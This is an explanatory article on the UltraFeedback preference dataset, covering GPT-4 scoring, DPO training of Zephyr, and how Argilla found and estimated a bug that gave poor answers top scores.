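# The UltraFeedback scoring bug and the corrected releases of the dataset

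## How UltraFeedback was scored and how models are trained on it

UltraFeedback is a public dataset for training chat models. It contains about 64,000 prompts (questions or tasks a user might type), four answers to each prompt from different AI models, and scores for every answer from OpenAI's model GPT-4. Researchers from Tsinghua University and several other institutions posted the first version of their paper about it on 2 October 2023. Later that month, Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public site for sharing models and datasets, used the data to train Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. On 27 November, the data-annotation company Argilla reported that, because of a bug, some very bad answers had the highest possible score. The damage such an error can do depends on where the score comes from and how training uses it.

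### What preference data is for

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up the faults of that writing along with the knowledge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good assistant should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies. Developers therefore continue the training on high-quality example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This teaches the model to imitate good answers but gives it no practice in telling them from mediocre ones.

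Preference data supplies that. Each preference pair contains a prompt and two answers, with the better answer marked "chosen" and the worse one marked "rejected". People also often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer themselves.

The older way to use such pairs has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives any answer a number that predicts how much people would prefer it. They then adjust the chat model by reinforcement learning so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started. The link between rewards and preferences is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

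$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one is 2 points higher, that answer has about an 88% chance.

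Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) surveyed the open datasets and found that most were small or limited to one task. OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons contain fewer than 20,000 pairs, and its larger summarization set covers only summaries. They used GPT-4 as the judge instead, assuming that a strong model can stand in for a human annotator.

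### Prompts and answers

The dataset has 63,967 prompts from six public sources. Cui and colleagues used all of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the training set of FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. They randomly drew 10,000 prompts each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two collections of model-written instructions and dialogues, and 20,000 from ShareGPT, where users post their conversations with ChatGPT. The rest came from FLAN, a large collection of language-processing tasks. The team took 3,000 prompts from its step-by-step reasoning part and ten per task from its three other parts. They also removed 48 prompts that overlapped with three test sets they meant to use later.

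The answers came from a pool of 17 models. Three were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. Ten were based on Meta's LLaMA models, ranging from the weak Alpaca-7B to LLaMA2-70B-Chat. The other four included Falcon-40B-Instruct and Pythia-12B. Each prompt went to four models picked at random.

The pool included several sizes of the same model so that answers in a similar style would vary in quality. Models from one series tend to write alike, and if all the good answers came from one series, a model trained on the data could learn to reward that style and ignore the content. LLaMA2-Chat, for example, was included in both its 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

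To vary the answers further, Cui and colleagues put a randomly drawn principle in front of each request. One principle was to admit uncertainty with words like "probably", and another was to end with a confidence level in percent. They wrote one principle per quality by hand, and GPT-4 generated ten more from each example. The 63,967 prompts yielded 255,864 answers, four fewer than if every prompt had four.

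### Two ways of scoring an answer

GPT-4 then judged every answer by two separate procedures. The first produced the aspect ratings, which are scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each request covered one of these qualities and contained the prompt and all four answers, which GPT-4 scored in a single reply. Cui and colleagues had the answers scored together for consistency, because a judge that sees one answer at a time may be stricter in some runs than in others.

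The paper prints the prompt for instruction-following in an appendix. It opens with an instruction to evaluate how well the output matches the intent behind the task. It then separates the goal of a task from its restrictions, such as a required style, format or method, and sets out in words what each score means:

- 1: the answer is irrelevant.
- 2: it addresses one aspect, and poorly.
- 3: it meets the goal or the restrictions and neglects the other, or it attends to both with slight deviations.
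- 4: it comes close, with minor deviations.
- 5: it meets all requirements.

There is little difference between the "slight" deviations that earn a 3 and the "minor" ones that earn a 4, but GPT-4 at least had a written standard to follow. It also had to give a rationale for every rating.

In one printed example, about the best time of day to take vitamin D, GPT-4 rated four answers for instruction-following. It gave Falcon's short reply a 3 for lack of detail, its own answer a 4, and the answers from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and the much smaller UltraLM-13B a 5 each. Such ties are to be expected on a five-point scale. The mean aspect rating, which averages an answer's four ratings, is finer because it moves in quarter-points and can take 17 values from 1 to 5.

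In the second procedure, GPT-4 wrote critiques, seeing the prompt and only one answer at a time. Cui and colleagues wrote the request in the first person, as if a student had handed in "my answer" and wanted a teacher's comments. They asked for specific and constructive feedback on the whole answer, covering the same four qualities, with suggestions for improvement. They told GPT-4 not to reveal a reference answer or add requirements that the task did not contain, and said it could leave out polite phrases.

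This prompt ends with a one-sentence instruction to rate the answer's overall quality from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). GPT-4 had to reply in a fixed format, with the feedback first and then a last line consisting of "Overall Score:" and a number. Because the score is part of a written reply, a program has to extract it from the text before it can fill a field in the dataset.

| | Aspect ratings | Overall score |
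|---|---|---|
| Answers in one request | All four | One |
| What GPT-4 judged | One quality at a time | The answer as a whole |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Written standard | A description of every level | Only the two ends of the scale |
| Accompanying text | A rationale for each rating | Feedback with advice |
| Numbers per answer | Four | One |

Middle scores are hard to check because the prompt doesn't describe those levels. Cui and colleagues also trained a model, UltraCM, to write critiques like GPT-4's, and they show its critique of a wrong solution to a math problem about a hotel bill. The critique corrects the length of the guest's stay from 13 hours to 17, calls the calculation incorrect, and ends with an overall score of 6. The scale doesn't define 6, so there is no way to tell whether that is too generous for a wrong result. A 10 given with a scathing critique can be checked,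 because the prompt defines 10 as the best.

The team had some evidence that aspect ratings were better than overall scores for training reward models. They trained one model on mean aspect ratings and another on overall scores, adding the same outside datasets to both, and tested how often each predicted human annotators' preferences. The first model predicted them correctly 71.0% of the time on average, and the second 69.9%. Most of that gap came from one of the four tests, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating separate qualities allows a more precise assessment, and that seeing four answers together keeps the standard consistent. Both explanations are plausible, but wrongly stored overall scores would also have produced a gap in this direction, and the experiment does not establish which of these causes was responsible.

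### From four scores to one pair

Training on pairs requires binarization, which turns the scored answers to a prompt into one chosen and one rejected answer. The four answers to a prompt can form six pairs, which makes roughly 384,000 possible pairs across the dataset. Cui and colleagues kept 340,025 of them for their reward model, while Zephyr's developers kept one pair per prompt.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They preferred this to always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer because it makes the pairs more diverse and the training task harder, since the model must sometimes distinguish between two answers of similar quality.

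According to the model card for Argilla's *notus-7b-v1*, a chat model that Argilla later trained with Zephyr's recipe, Zephyr's training pairs were based on the `overall_score` field, the number from the end of the critique. The Zephyr paper instead refers to the "highest mean score", which sounds like the mean aspect rating and would lead a reader to think that the bug could not have affected the model. Argilla's account is the better guide to what Zephyr learned from, because Argilla had examined the training pairs themselves.

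The rule is much more sensitive to a score that is too high than to one that is too low. Suppose four answers deserve 8, 7, 6 and 4. If all the scores are right, the rule chooses the 8 and may reject any of the others. If the field instead shows a 10 for the answer that deserved a 4, the rule chooses the worst answer. Whichever other answer is drawn as the rejected one, the pair is flipped, meaning that its chosen answer is the worse of the two. If the field instead shows a 1 for the best answer and the other scores are right, the rule chooses the 7, and the pair is flipped only if the best answer is drawn, which happens one time in three.

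### What a pair does to the model

Tunstall and colleagues built Zephyr from Mistral-7B, an open model from the company Mistral. They first fine-tuned it for one epoch, or one pass through the data, on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat. They had filtered these down from 1.47 million, partly because models trained on the full set would respond that they had no personal experiences, even to questions such as how to clean a car. They then trained the model for three epochs on the UltraFeedback pairs. Runs of this kind took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips, and no step required human labelling.

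For the second stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The idea is to solve the older method's problem on paper first. If a model should earn as much reward as possible while staying close to a reference model, the best solution has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer and multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this formula expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

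$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. It depends only on the prompt, however. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

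$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser").
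- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage.
- $s(y)$ is the shift of an answer: positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, negative if less.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. Zephyr used 0.1.
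- $m$ is the margin, the shift of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, multiplied by $\beta$.
- $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Each pair pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, relative to the reference model. The weight of this push depends on the margin. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of about 0.69 and a weight of one half. At a margin of 2, the weight falls to 0.12 and the pair hardly moves the model. At a margin of −2, where the model still favours the rejected answer, the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues report that this weighting is important because the model can degenerate without it.

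With clean data, the weighting gives more influence to pairs that the model has not yet learned. But if the model has learned from thousands of correct pairs to favour accurate answers, a flipped pair that marks an inaccurate answer as chosen has a negative margin and also gets a large weight, because the method cannot distinguish a hard example from a wrong label.

The loss does not contain the scores either. GPT-4's scores are used only to determine which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, so a 10 against a 9 counts exactly as much as a 10 against a 2. Cui and colleagues, however, trained their reward models with a loss that includes the gap between the two scores. A larger gap requires a wider separation between the answers, so a false 10 could do extra harm there.

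Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr on the pairs for three epochs. After the first epoch, the model ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in every training pair, including any that were flipped.

"Ranked" here refers to probabilities relative to the reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the training from Zephyr's starting point and tested the result on UltraFeedback pairs that the model had not seen. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer had the higher probability relative to the reference in 71.8% of pairs, but the higher plain probability in only 49.5%, about chance. DPO had shifted the model toward the labels without, in many cases, making the chosen answer the more probable one. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the figure for plain probabilities rose to 60.5%. A lower $\beta$ thus lets the pairs, good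 and bad, change the model's behaviour more.

### Use of the dataset since 2023

The Allen Institute for AI adopted Zephyr's recipe for Tulu 2 in 2023, as Liu and colleagues note. UltraFeedback is still used long after the models that generated its answers went out of date. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes it as a widely used open preference dataset and studies 500 of its binarized pairs.

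In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use UltraFeedback as the main source of prompts for a new method of collecting preference data. They generate new answers with 30 newer models and compare several ways of picking a pair. One is Zephyr's rule, which chooses the best of four answers and rejects a random one of the other three. DPO training on these pairs raised the average on four benchmarks by 0.036 over the starting model, nearly the same as the 0.037 from UltraFeedback's original pairs. Pairing the best answer with the worst raised it by 0.111.

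That result casts doubt on the case for random rejection but does not settle it. The best-and-worst method picked from all 30 answers, while the older rule picked from only four, so part of the advantage may come from the larger pool. Melikidze and colleagues kept their scoring close to the original design. Their judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities, and the answer with the highest average is chosen.

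## How Argilla found the wrong scores

Argilla found the bug by reading the data. In late 2023 the company was starting to build distilabel, its software for producing training data with AI feedback, and it studied UltraFeedback for that work. It used its own annotation tool, also called Argilla, which shows a dataset's records one at a time and lets the user sort and filter them.

### Reading the answers at 10

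Argilla describes the discovery in its blog post on Notus, the chat model it was preparing at the time. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by score, highest first, and saw that many at the top were poor. They found this mismatch in both the original dataset and the pairs that Hugging Face had used for Zephyr. When they then displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores, they saw highly negative critiques of answers that had scored 10.

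Anyone with a copy of the dataset can repeat the audit:

1. For each prompt, find the answer with the highest overall score. This is the answer that Zephyr's rule would choose.
2. Sort the prompts by that score and keep those at 10.
3. Put the critique next to the score and read both.
4. Mark every record in which the critique condemns an answer that has a 10.
5. Work out what the marked records have in common, and search the rest of the dataset for it.

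GPT-4 wrote each critique and its overall score together, so the two should agree. A reader can spot a conflict between them without knowing the correct answer to the prompt.

The fullest record of the audit is a GitHub discussion, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), which a member of Argilla's Notus project opened on 27 November 2023. The member reported going through a few hundred answers scored 10 and finding that, judging by the critiques, most were "totally useless".

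The prompt in one record from the discussion asks the model to act as a customer-service chatbot for the bank Wells Fargo. The model was supposed to request the customer's information in JSON, a structured text format, and then start the chat, but its answer is blank. GPT-4's critique mentions the missing output, yet the overall score is 10. A model trained on this record with Zephyr's rule would learn to prefer an empty reply to a real attempt at the task.

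Sorting was important because bad scores are rare in the dataset as a whole, whereas dvsrepo found that most of the answers scored 10 were bad. Argilla later estimated about 2,000 cases, or 3% of the prompts, so a person reading 100 prompts at random would come across about three. Cui and colleagues had people check a random sample. Three annotators compared 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, and on average agreed with GPT-4 59.7% of the time. A pair shows only two of a prompt's four answers, so one or two of the 100 UltraFeedback pairs would probably include a false 10. People and GPT-4 already disagreed on about 40 pairs in every 100, so one or two more would not have stood out.

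### Reporting the bug

In the message of 27 November, dvsrepo also wrote that answers with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one. dvsrepo gave 10, 8 and 7.5 as possible results, followed by "who knows!", so Argilla was still guessing how far the problem extended.

Argilla reported the bug to the dataset's authors as issue 8 in UltraFeedback's GitHub repository. It also told the H4 team, the group at Hugging Face that had built Zephyr. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the team responded very quickly and ran an additional experiment to test picking pairs by mean aspect rating instead.

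On 29 November, plaguss, another contributor to the GitHub discussion, posted a first attempt to count the cases. Argilla announced the release of its model on 1 December without waiting for a repaired dataset, having picked the training pairs by mean aspect rating (Bartolome, Martin and Vila, 2023, *Notus*).

Argilla also corrected its own account of the bug. An early version of its model card gave the score beside the negative critiques as 10, the highest possible. An edit by dvilasuero changed this to 10 "for most cases", which allows for some bad answers with high scores below 10.

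### Counting the cases

There were too many critiques, 64,000, to read by hand, so dvsrepo proposed using a program to check whether the critique of each prompt's top-scored answer was positive or negative in tone. People could then review the records that had a high score but a negative critique. dvsrepo suggested starting with TextBlob, a simple and very fast text-analysis tool, because GPT-4 used such expressive language about very bad answers.

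plaguss chose a version of DistilBERT instead, finding it more accurate. DistilBERT is a small language model, and this version sorts text into positive and negative. It returns a label and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, which plaguss turned into a single sentiment score:

$$s = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the label is positive} \\ 1 - c & \text{if the label is negative} \end{cases}$$

The score is therefore near 0 for a critique that the classifier confidently labels negative and near 1 for one it confidently labels positive. A score around 0.5 means neither label was clearly more likely, and plaguss thought those records deserved a closer look.

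About 1,800 records had an overall score of 10 and a sentiment score below 0.3. plaguss judged that most of these needed a new overall score. Among records with overall scores from 8 to just under 10, plaguss looked only at critiques with a sentiment score below 0.001 and found that even these answers were "mostly ok", though imperfect.

That second finding makes it unlikely that many of the worst answers had ended up with an 8 or a 9. It also shows that a negative critique is weak evidence on its own. GPT-4 had been instructed to suggest improvements, so it could list faults even in a good answer. The screen was useful because it looked for negative critiques paired with a score that should have meant the answer had no faults.

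In the model card, Argilla gives a working figure of about 2,000 problematic examples, which may be the same count rounded up. Two thousand is 3.1% of the prompts and 0.8% of the 255,864 answers. The share of prompts is the relevant figure for Zephyr, which learned from one pair per prompt.

The figure remained an estimate. The screen covered only one answer per prompt, so it could find only one false 10 even if a prompt had two. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / argilla-io/notus issues and pull requests* lists the discussion as still open almost two years later, with no comments beyond the original three.

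### The correlation that changed sign

plaguss also posted the correlation between overall score and sentiment score for five subsets of the records. A correlation lies between −1 and +1. Here it is positive if higher scores tend to go with more positive critiques, and negative if higher scores tend to go with more negative ones.

| Subset label | Records | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62,670 | +0.35 |
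| 6 | 61,895 | +0.33 |
| 7 | 58,044 | +0.25 |
| 8 | 42,703 | −0.05 |
| 9 | 9,964 | −0.60 |

The labels appear to be minimum scores, so "5" means a score of 5 or higher. The five subsets add up to 235,276 records, more than the 63,967 prompts in the dataset, so they must overlap. Each subset is also smaller than the one before it, as it would be if plaguss had raised the minimum step by step. If the labels are minimums, subtracting neighbouring rows shows that about 32,700 prompts, roughly half of the dataset, have a top score between 8 and just under 9. Another 9,964 would have a top score of 9 or more.

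In the widest subset the correlation is positive, as expected, because GPT-4 usually had more to criticise in a best answer it gave only a 5 or a 6 than in an answer it gave an 8 or a 9. Some decline is normal as the minimum score rises, because a narrower range of scores leaves less difference for the critiques to reflect. But a narrower range pulls the correlation toward zero and does not by itself produce a value of −0.60.

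In the last subset, the scores run only from 9 to 10. A strongly negative correlation means answers scored 10 tend to have less favorable critiques than answers scored 9. No sensible judge would score that way, so the error must be at the very top of the scale.

A minority of bad records can make the correlation strongly negative. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 60 score 9 and 40 score 10. All the answers with a 9 have positive critiques (sentiment 1), as do half of those with a 10. The other 20 have negative critiques (sentiment 0). The correlation is then −0.61, almost exactly the value plaguss found, although only a fifth of the critiques are negative. The real data are messier, and plaguss did not post the number of 10s, but the proportions are similar, with the 1,800 flagged records making up 18% of the last subset. They make up only 3% of the subset labelled 5, where tens of thousands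 of ordinary records outweigh them.

### How the classifier failed

dvsrepo soon doubted the sentiment scores. The doubt came from a list of answers at 10, sorted with the most positive critiques first. A record near the top of such a list should be a good answer with a glowing critique. The one that dvsrepo picked out was the blank reply to the Wells Fargo prompt, and the classifier had labelled its critique positive with 99% confidence.

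dvsrepo first asked about the formula for negative labels. The formula was sound, and it had not altered this score, because the label was positive. The classifier itself had misread the text. plaguss replied that there seemed to be an error with that record "and many of them", and posted a second critique for comparison. In that case the task was to write a question based on a scientific fact, and the model had asked whether it could help with something else. The classifier gave this critique a sentiment score of 0.0002, which is correct. Both critiques open with the statement that the response didn't follow the instruction, yet their scores lie at opposite ends of the scale.

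The wording of the rest may explain the difference. Of the six sentences in the critique of the blank answer, one restates the task, only two report a failure, and the last three give friendly advice, including that it is fine to admit uncertainty and that honesty is crucial in customer service. In the other critique, GPT-4 wrote bluntly that the response failed to follow the instruction "at all" and had no value to the user. A classifier that responds to tone could easily miss a total failure in the first critique because GPT-4 described it kindly. Neither contributor tested this explanation.

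The classifier's training also makes such mistakes unsurprising. Its developers fine-tuned it on SST-2, a set of phrases and sentences from film reviews, where the tone usually matches the verdict. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* reports 91.3% accuracy on examples of the same kind. It also warns that irrelevant words can change the result. A sentence saying that a film was shot in France gets a 0.89 probability of a positive label, but changing the country to Afghanistan lowers it to 0.08.

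The classifier may also have made errors on long critiques, because its training examples were cut off at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average UltraFeedback critique has 143. Length cannot explain the Wells Fargo case, however, since that critique has only about 80 words.

Even at 91.3% accuracy, the classifier would mislabel about 5,600 of the dataset's 63,967 top-scored answers, nearly three times the number of cases Argilla was looking for. Limiting the search to answers that scored 10 removes most of the false alarms, but it still misses bad answers whose critiques the classifier labels positive. It missed the blank reply for this reason. The true number of wrong scores could therefore be higher than the 1,800 flagged, though some of the flagged records may have deserved their 10.

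### Three checks compared

An auditor can also compare each answer's overall score with its mean aspect rating, in addition to reading records and measuring the tone of critiques. GPT-4 produced the two in separate requests, so an error in recording one doesn't necessarily affect the other.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand | Any conflict that a reader notices, including odd cases such as blank answers | Everything outside the few hundred records that someone reads |
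| Critique sentiment | High scores beside openly harsh critiques, across the whole dataset | Failures that GPT-4 described in a friendly tone |
| Overall score against mean aspect rating | High scores for answers that GPT-4 rated poorly elsewhere, whatever the tone of the critique | Mistakes that GPT-4 made in both procedures |

Reading by hand is the most reliable of these methods for any single record, but Argilla's readers mostly relied on GPT-4's own critiques. If GPT-4 had praised a false answer and given it a 10, the critique would have matched the score, and only a reader who knew the subject could have caught the error.

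Argilla also started from the top-scored answers, both in its reading and in the sentiment screen. That was sensible for finding false 10s, but both checks would miss an excellent answer with a false 1, because it would not be among the top-scored answers. Comparing the overall score with the aspect ratings works for all four answers to a prompt and could reveal scores that were too high or too low.

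That comparison produces many false alarms. When Argilla picked the chosen answers by mean aspect rating instead of overall score, the choice changed for about half of the prompts, or roughly 32,000. That is 16 times the estimated number of false 10s, so most of the changes must have another cause. For example, if one answer has an overall score of 8 and a mean aspect rating of 4.25, and another has 7 and 4.5, the choice changes even though neither record has an error.

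An auditor would do better to look for large conflicts, such as an overall score of 10 beside a mean aspect rating of 2 or less. This check can still miss bad answers. A blank reply contains no false statements, so GPT-4 might rate it 5 for truthfulness and honesty and 1 for the other two qualities, giving a mean of 3, which is above the cutoff. Checking the instruction-following rating separately would catch such replies.

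Researchers still use aspect ratings to filter the data. *MAPES* (2026), which presents a method for training a model on several values at once, starts from binarized UltraFeedback pairs. It removes pairs with missing ratings, pairs whose chosen answer has a lower score than the rejected one, and pairs with extremely long responses. Its appendix reports that about 36,000 of 55,000 pairs remained, but gives the number as 43,080 in a more detailed description. Both figures combine the effects of all three filters, so neither shows how many labels were wrong. Filtering by score can keep a false 10 out of training, but it also discards pairs where GPT-4's two procedures simply disagreed, and it does not identify which scores need repair.

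## Telling a recording error from a real disagreement between ratings

A recording error occurs when the number in the dataset differs from the number GPT-4 wrote. Checking GPT-4's original reply would reveal it. The ratings really disagree when GPT-4 gives one answer the best overall score and another the best mean aspect rating, and the dataset records both correctly. In that case, checking GPT-4's replies cannot show which answer is better. A count of how often the two scores favor different answers includes both recording errors and real disagreements. In UltraFeedback, real disagreements are much more common than the bug.

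### How a 1 could become a 10

dvsrepo did not identify the code that had turned scores of 1 or less into 10, 8.0 or 7.5. One simple rule would produce all three numbers:

$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 10s & \text{if } s \le 1 \\ s & \text{if } s > 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the score GPT-4 wrote and $f(s)$ is the score in the dataset. A 1 becomes 10, a 0.8 becomes 8.0 and a 0.75 becomes 7.5. This rule is inferred from the pattern and is not a documented cause. dvsrepo suggested dividing the affected scores by ten. That fits the rule but only weakly supports it, because dividing by ten is also a quick way to turn a 10 into a 1.

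Such a rule could have had a sensible purpose. The prompt asked for a number from 1 to 10, but GPT-4 may sometimes have written "8/10", which a program would calculate as 0.8. Multiplying by ten restores the 8. But the rule also treats a plain 1, the lowest score, as if it were 10/10 and turns it into a 10.

If that is what happened, a stored 8.0 that started as 0.8 is correct, because GPT-4's 0.8 stood for eight out of ten. This would explain why plaguss found that answers with scores from 8 to just under 10 were mostly acceptable, even those with very negative critiques. It would also mean dvsrepo was wrong to count 8.0 and 7.5 among the false scores. dvsrepo did not cite a specific bad answer with either score.

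Counting the overall scores of 1 in the uncorrected dataset would test the rule. There should be almost none, because each would have become a 10. If many remain, the rule is wrong or the program applied it only to some replies.

This bug did more harm than many others would have because it changed the order of the answers, moving the lowest-scoring ones to the top. If a program had instead multiplied every score by ten, or added two points to each, the order would have stayed the same, and so would Zephyr's training pairs.

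### One prompt with a false 10

The effect is easiest to see with invented scores for four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Mean aspect rating | Overall score from GPT-4 | Overall score in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.75 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3.25 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 1.25 | 1 | 10 |

Both of GPT-4's procedures rank A first here, then B, C and D, so the conflict in the last column comes only from the recording error.

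With the correct scores, Zephyr's rule chooses A and rejects one of the other three at random, so D appears in only a third of the draws, always as the rejected answer. With the scores in the dataset, the rule always chooses D. The possible pairs are then D over A, D over B and D over C, all of which reverse the correct order, and the model learns to prefer D.

D is certain to be chosen unless another answer also has a 10, in which case the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Such ties should be uncommon, since fewer than 10,000 prompts appear to have a top score of 9 or more.

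The error would do less harm to a reward model trained on all six possible pairs. The three pairs without D (A over B, A over C and B over C) are still correct and the three with D are flipped, so half of the training signal from this prompt is wrong, compared with all of it under Zephyr's rule.

### Why picking the top score magnifies the error

The same 2,000 or so false scores therefore make up a different share of the data depending on how a developer uses it. The figures below assume one false 10 per prompt, given to the worst answer, with no ties:

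| Use of the scores | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer by itself | 2,000 | 255,864 answers | 0.8% |
| All six pairs per prompt | 6,000 | 383,802 pairs | 1.6% |
| Top answer against a random other | 2,000 | 63,967 pairs | 3.1% |

If a developer picked the chosen answer at random, a false 10 would be chosen in only 0.8% of pairs. Picking the maximum raises this to 3.1%, because one false 10 among four answers is enough to decide the choice. If a share $p$ of answers has a false 10, and these errors are independent of each other, the share of prompts with at least one is

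$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{for small } p,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers per prompt. With $p = 0.0078$ and $n = 4$, the result is again 3.1%. With 30 answers per prompt, the number that Melikidze and colleagues generated for their newer dataset, the same error rate would put a false 10 in 21% of prompts. A larger pool gives a developer better answers to choose from, but it also gives a faulty score more chances to win.

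False 1s would do much less damage, because they matter only when they fall on the best answer and the random draw then picks that answer as the rejected one. If 2,000 randomly selected answers had a false 1, this would flip about 167 pairs (2,000 × 1/4 × 1/3), or 0.26% of the total, which is one twelfth of the damage from the false 10s.

### What the 50% figure measures

For about 50% of the prompts, the answer with the highest mean aspect rating was not the one with the highest overall score. Even if every false 10 changed the choice of answer, the bug would explain only about 6% of these cases. Argilla gives no breakdown of the rest in its blog post or model card.

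Two methods that each picked one of four answers at random would disagree 75% of the time, so 50% is a large disagreement. But even fairly modest disagreement about pairs of answers can change a large share of the top choices, because the top answer has to stay ahead of three others. Suppose two scores order any given pair the same way 80% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, both scores would put the same answer first only 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). The actual figure would probably be higher, because real comparisons are not independent and a clear winner is less likely to lose its place.

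People also often disagree. In the human check by Cui and colleagues, any two of the three annotators agreed on only 55% to 58% of the pairs, compared with 33% for random choices between a win, a tie and a loss. A change in half of the chosen answers therefore does not by itself show that the data is faulty or that half of Zephyr's choices were wrong. For many of these prompts, the two answers may be about equally good.

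### Ties for first place

Some of the changed choices probably reflect no preference. If two answers share the highest mean aspect rating, a program has to pick one arbitrarily, such as by taking the first in the list, and the overall score may favour the other.

The size of the training set for Cui and colleagues' reward model gives a rough idea of how common ties are. They used 340,025 of the 383,802 possible pairs, leaving out 43,777, or 11%. They do not explain why, but most of the omitted pairs are probably ties, since two answers with equal ratings cannot be split into a chosen and a rejected answer.

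Only a tie for first place can change the chosen answer. In the extreme case, where every missing pair is a tie for first place on a different prompt and the program picks the same answer as the overall score half the time, ties would change the choice for about 21,900 prompts, or 34%. If ties were equally common at the top, in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking, the figure would be about 11%. So ties in the mean aspect ratings are unlikely to explain the whole 50%, though ties in the overall scores would add to their effect.

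An experiment from the same year shows how much ties can inflate a figure for disagreement. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared ratings, in which a judge scores each answer alone from 1 to 7, with rankings, in which a judge sees two answers and picks the better one or calls them equal. They used Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, to generate five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4, judged the answers both ways, and people did the same for a smaller set. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked every pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, Bansal and colleagues counted the pair as equal.

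They report that ratings and rankings disagree in about 60% of comparisons. Their detailed results show what that consists of:

| Result | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 comparisons) | People (500 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings agree | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| They give opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

In most of the disagreements, one side is a tie and the other isn't. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave equal ratings to 57% of the pairs, compared with about 11% in UltraFeedback. The difference makes sense because all of Bansal and colleagues' answers came from one model, and the judge gave each a single whole number. UltraFeedback's answers came from models of very different strength, and its scores are averages of four ratings, which can take more values.

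When ratings and rankings both produced a winner, the winners differed in 38% of cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people. Arbitrary tie-breaking cannot explain these differences.

### Scoring alone and scoring together

Because GPT-4 saw one answer at a time for the overall scores and all four together for the aspect ratings, the order can change even if it values the same things both times. A simple model of a score is

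$$s_i = q_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $b_i$ is how generous the judge happens to be in that request, and $e_i$ is any remaining random error. When the judge scores all four answers together, they share the same $b$, which drops out of every comparison between them. When it scores them separately, each answer has its own $b$. If one answer deserves an 8 and another a 7.5, half a point of strictness toward the better one and half a point of generosity toward the other will reverse them.

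A judge that scores several answers together may favour one because of its place in the list. Cui and colleagues saw this in SteamSHP, a small reward model that reads two answers at once and picks the better one. On one set of human preferences, it was right 72.0% of the time when the preferred answer came first and 38.8% when it came second. GPT-4 is a much stronger judge, so the effect in UltraFeedback could be far smaller. But averaging four ratings would not remove it if GPT-4 saw the answers in the same order each time.

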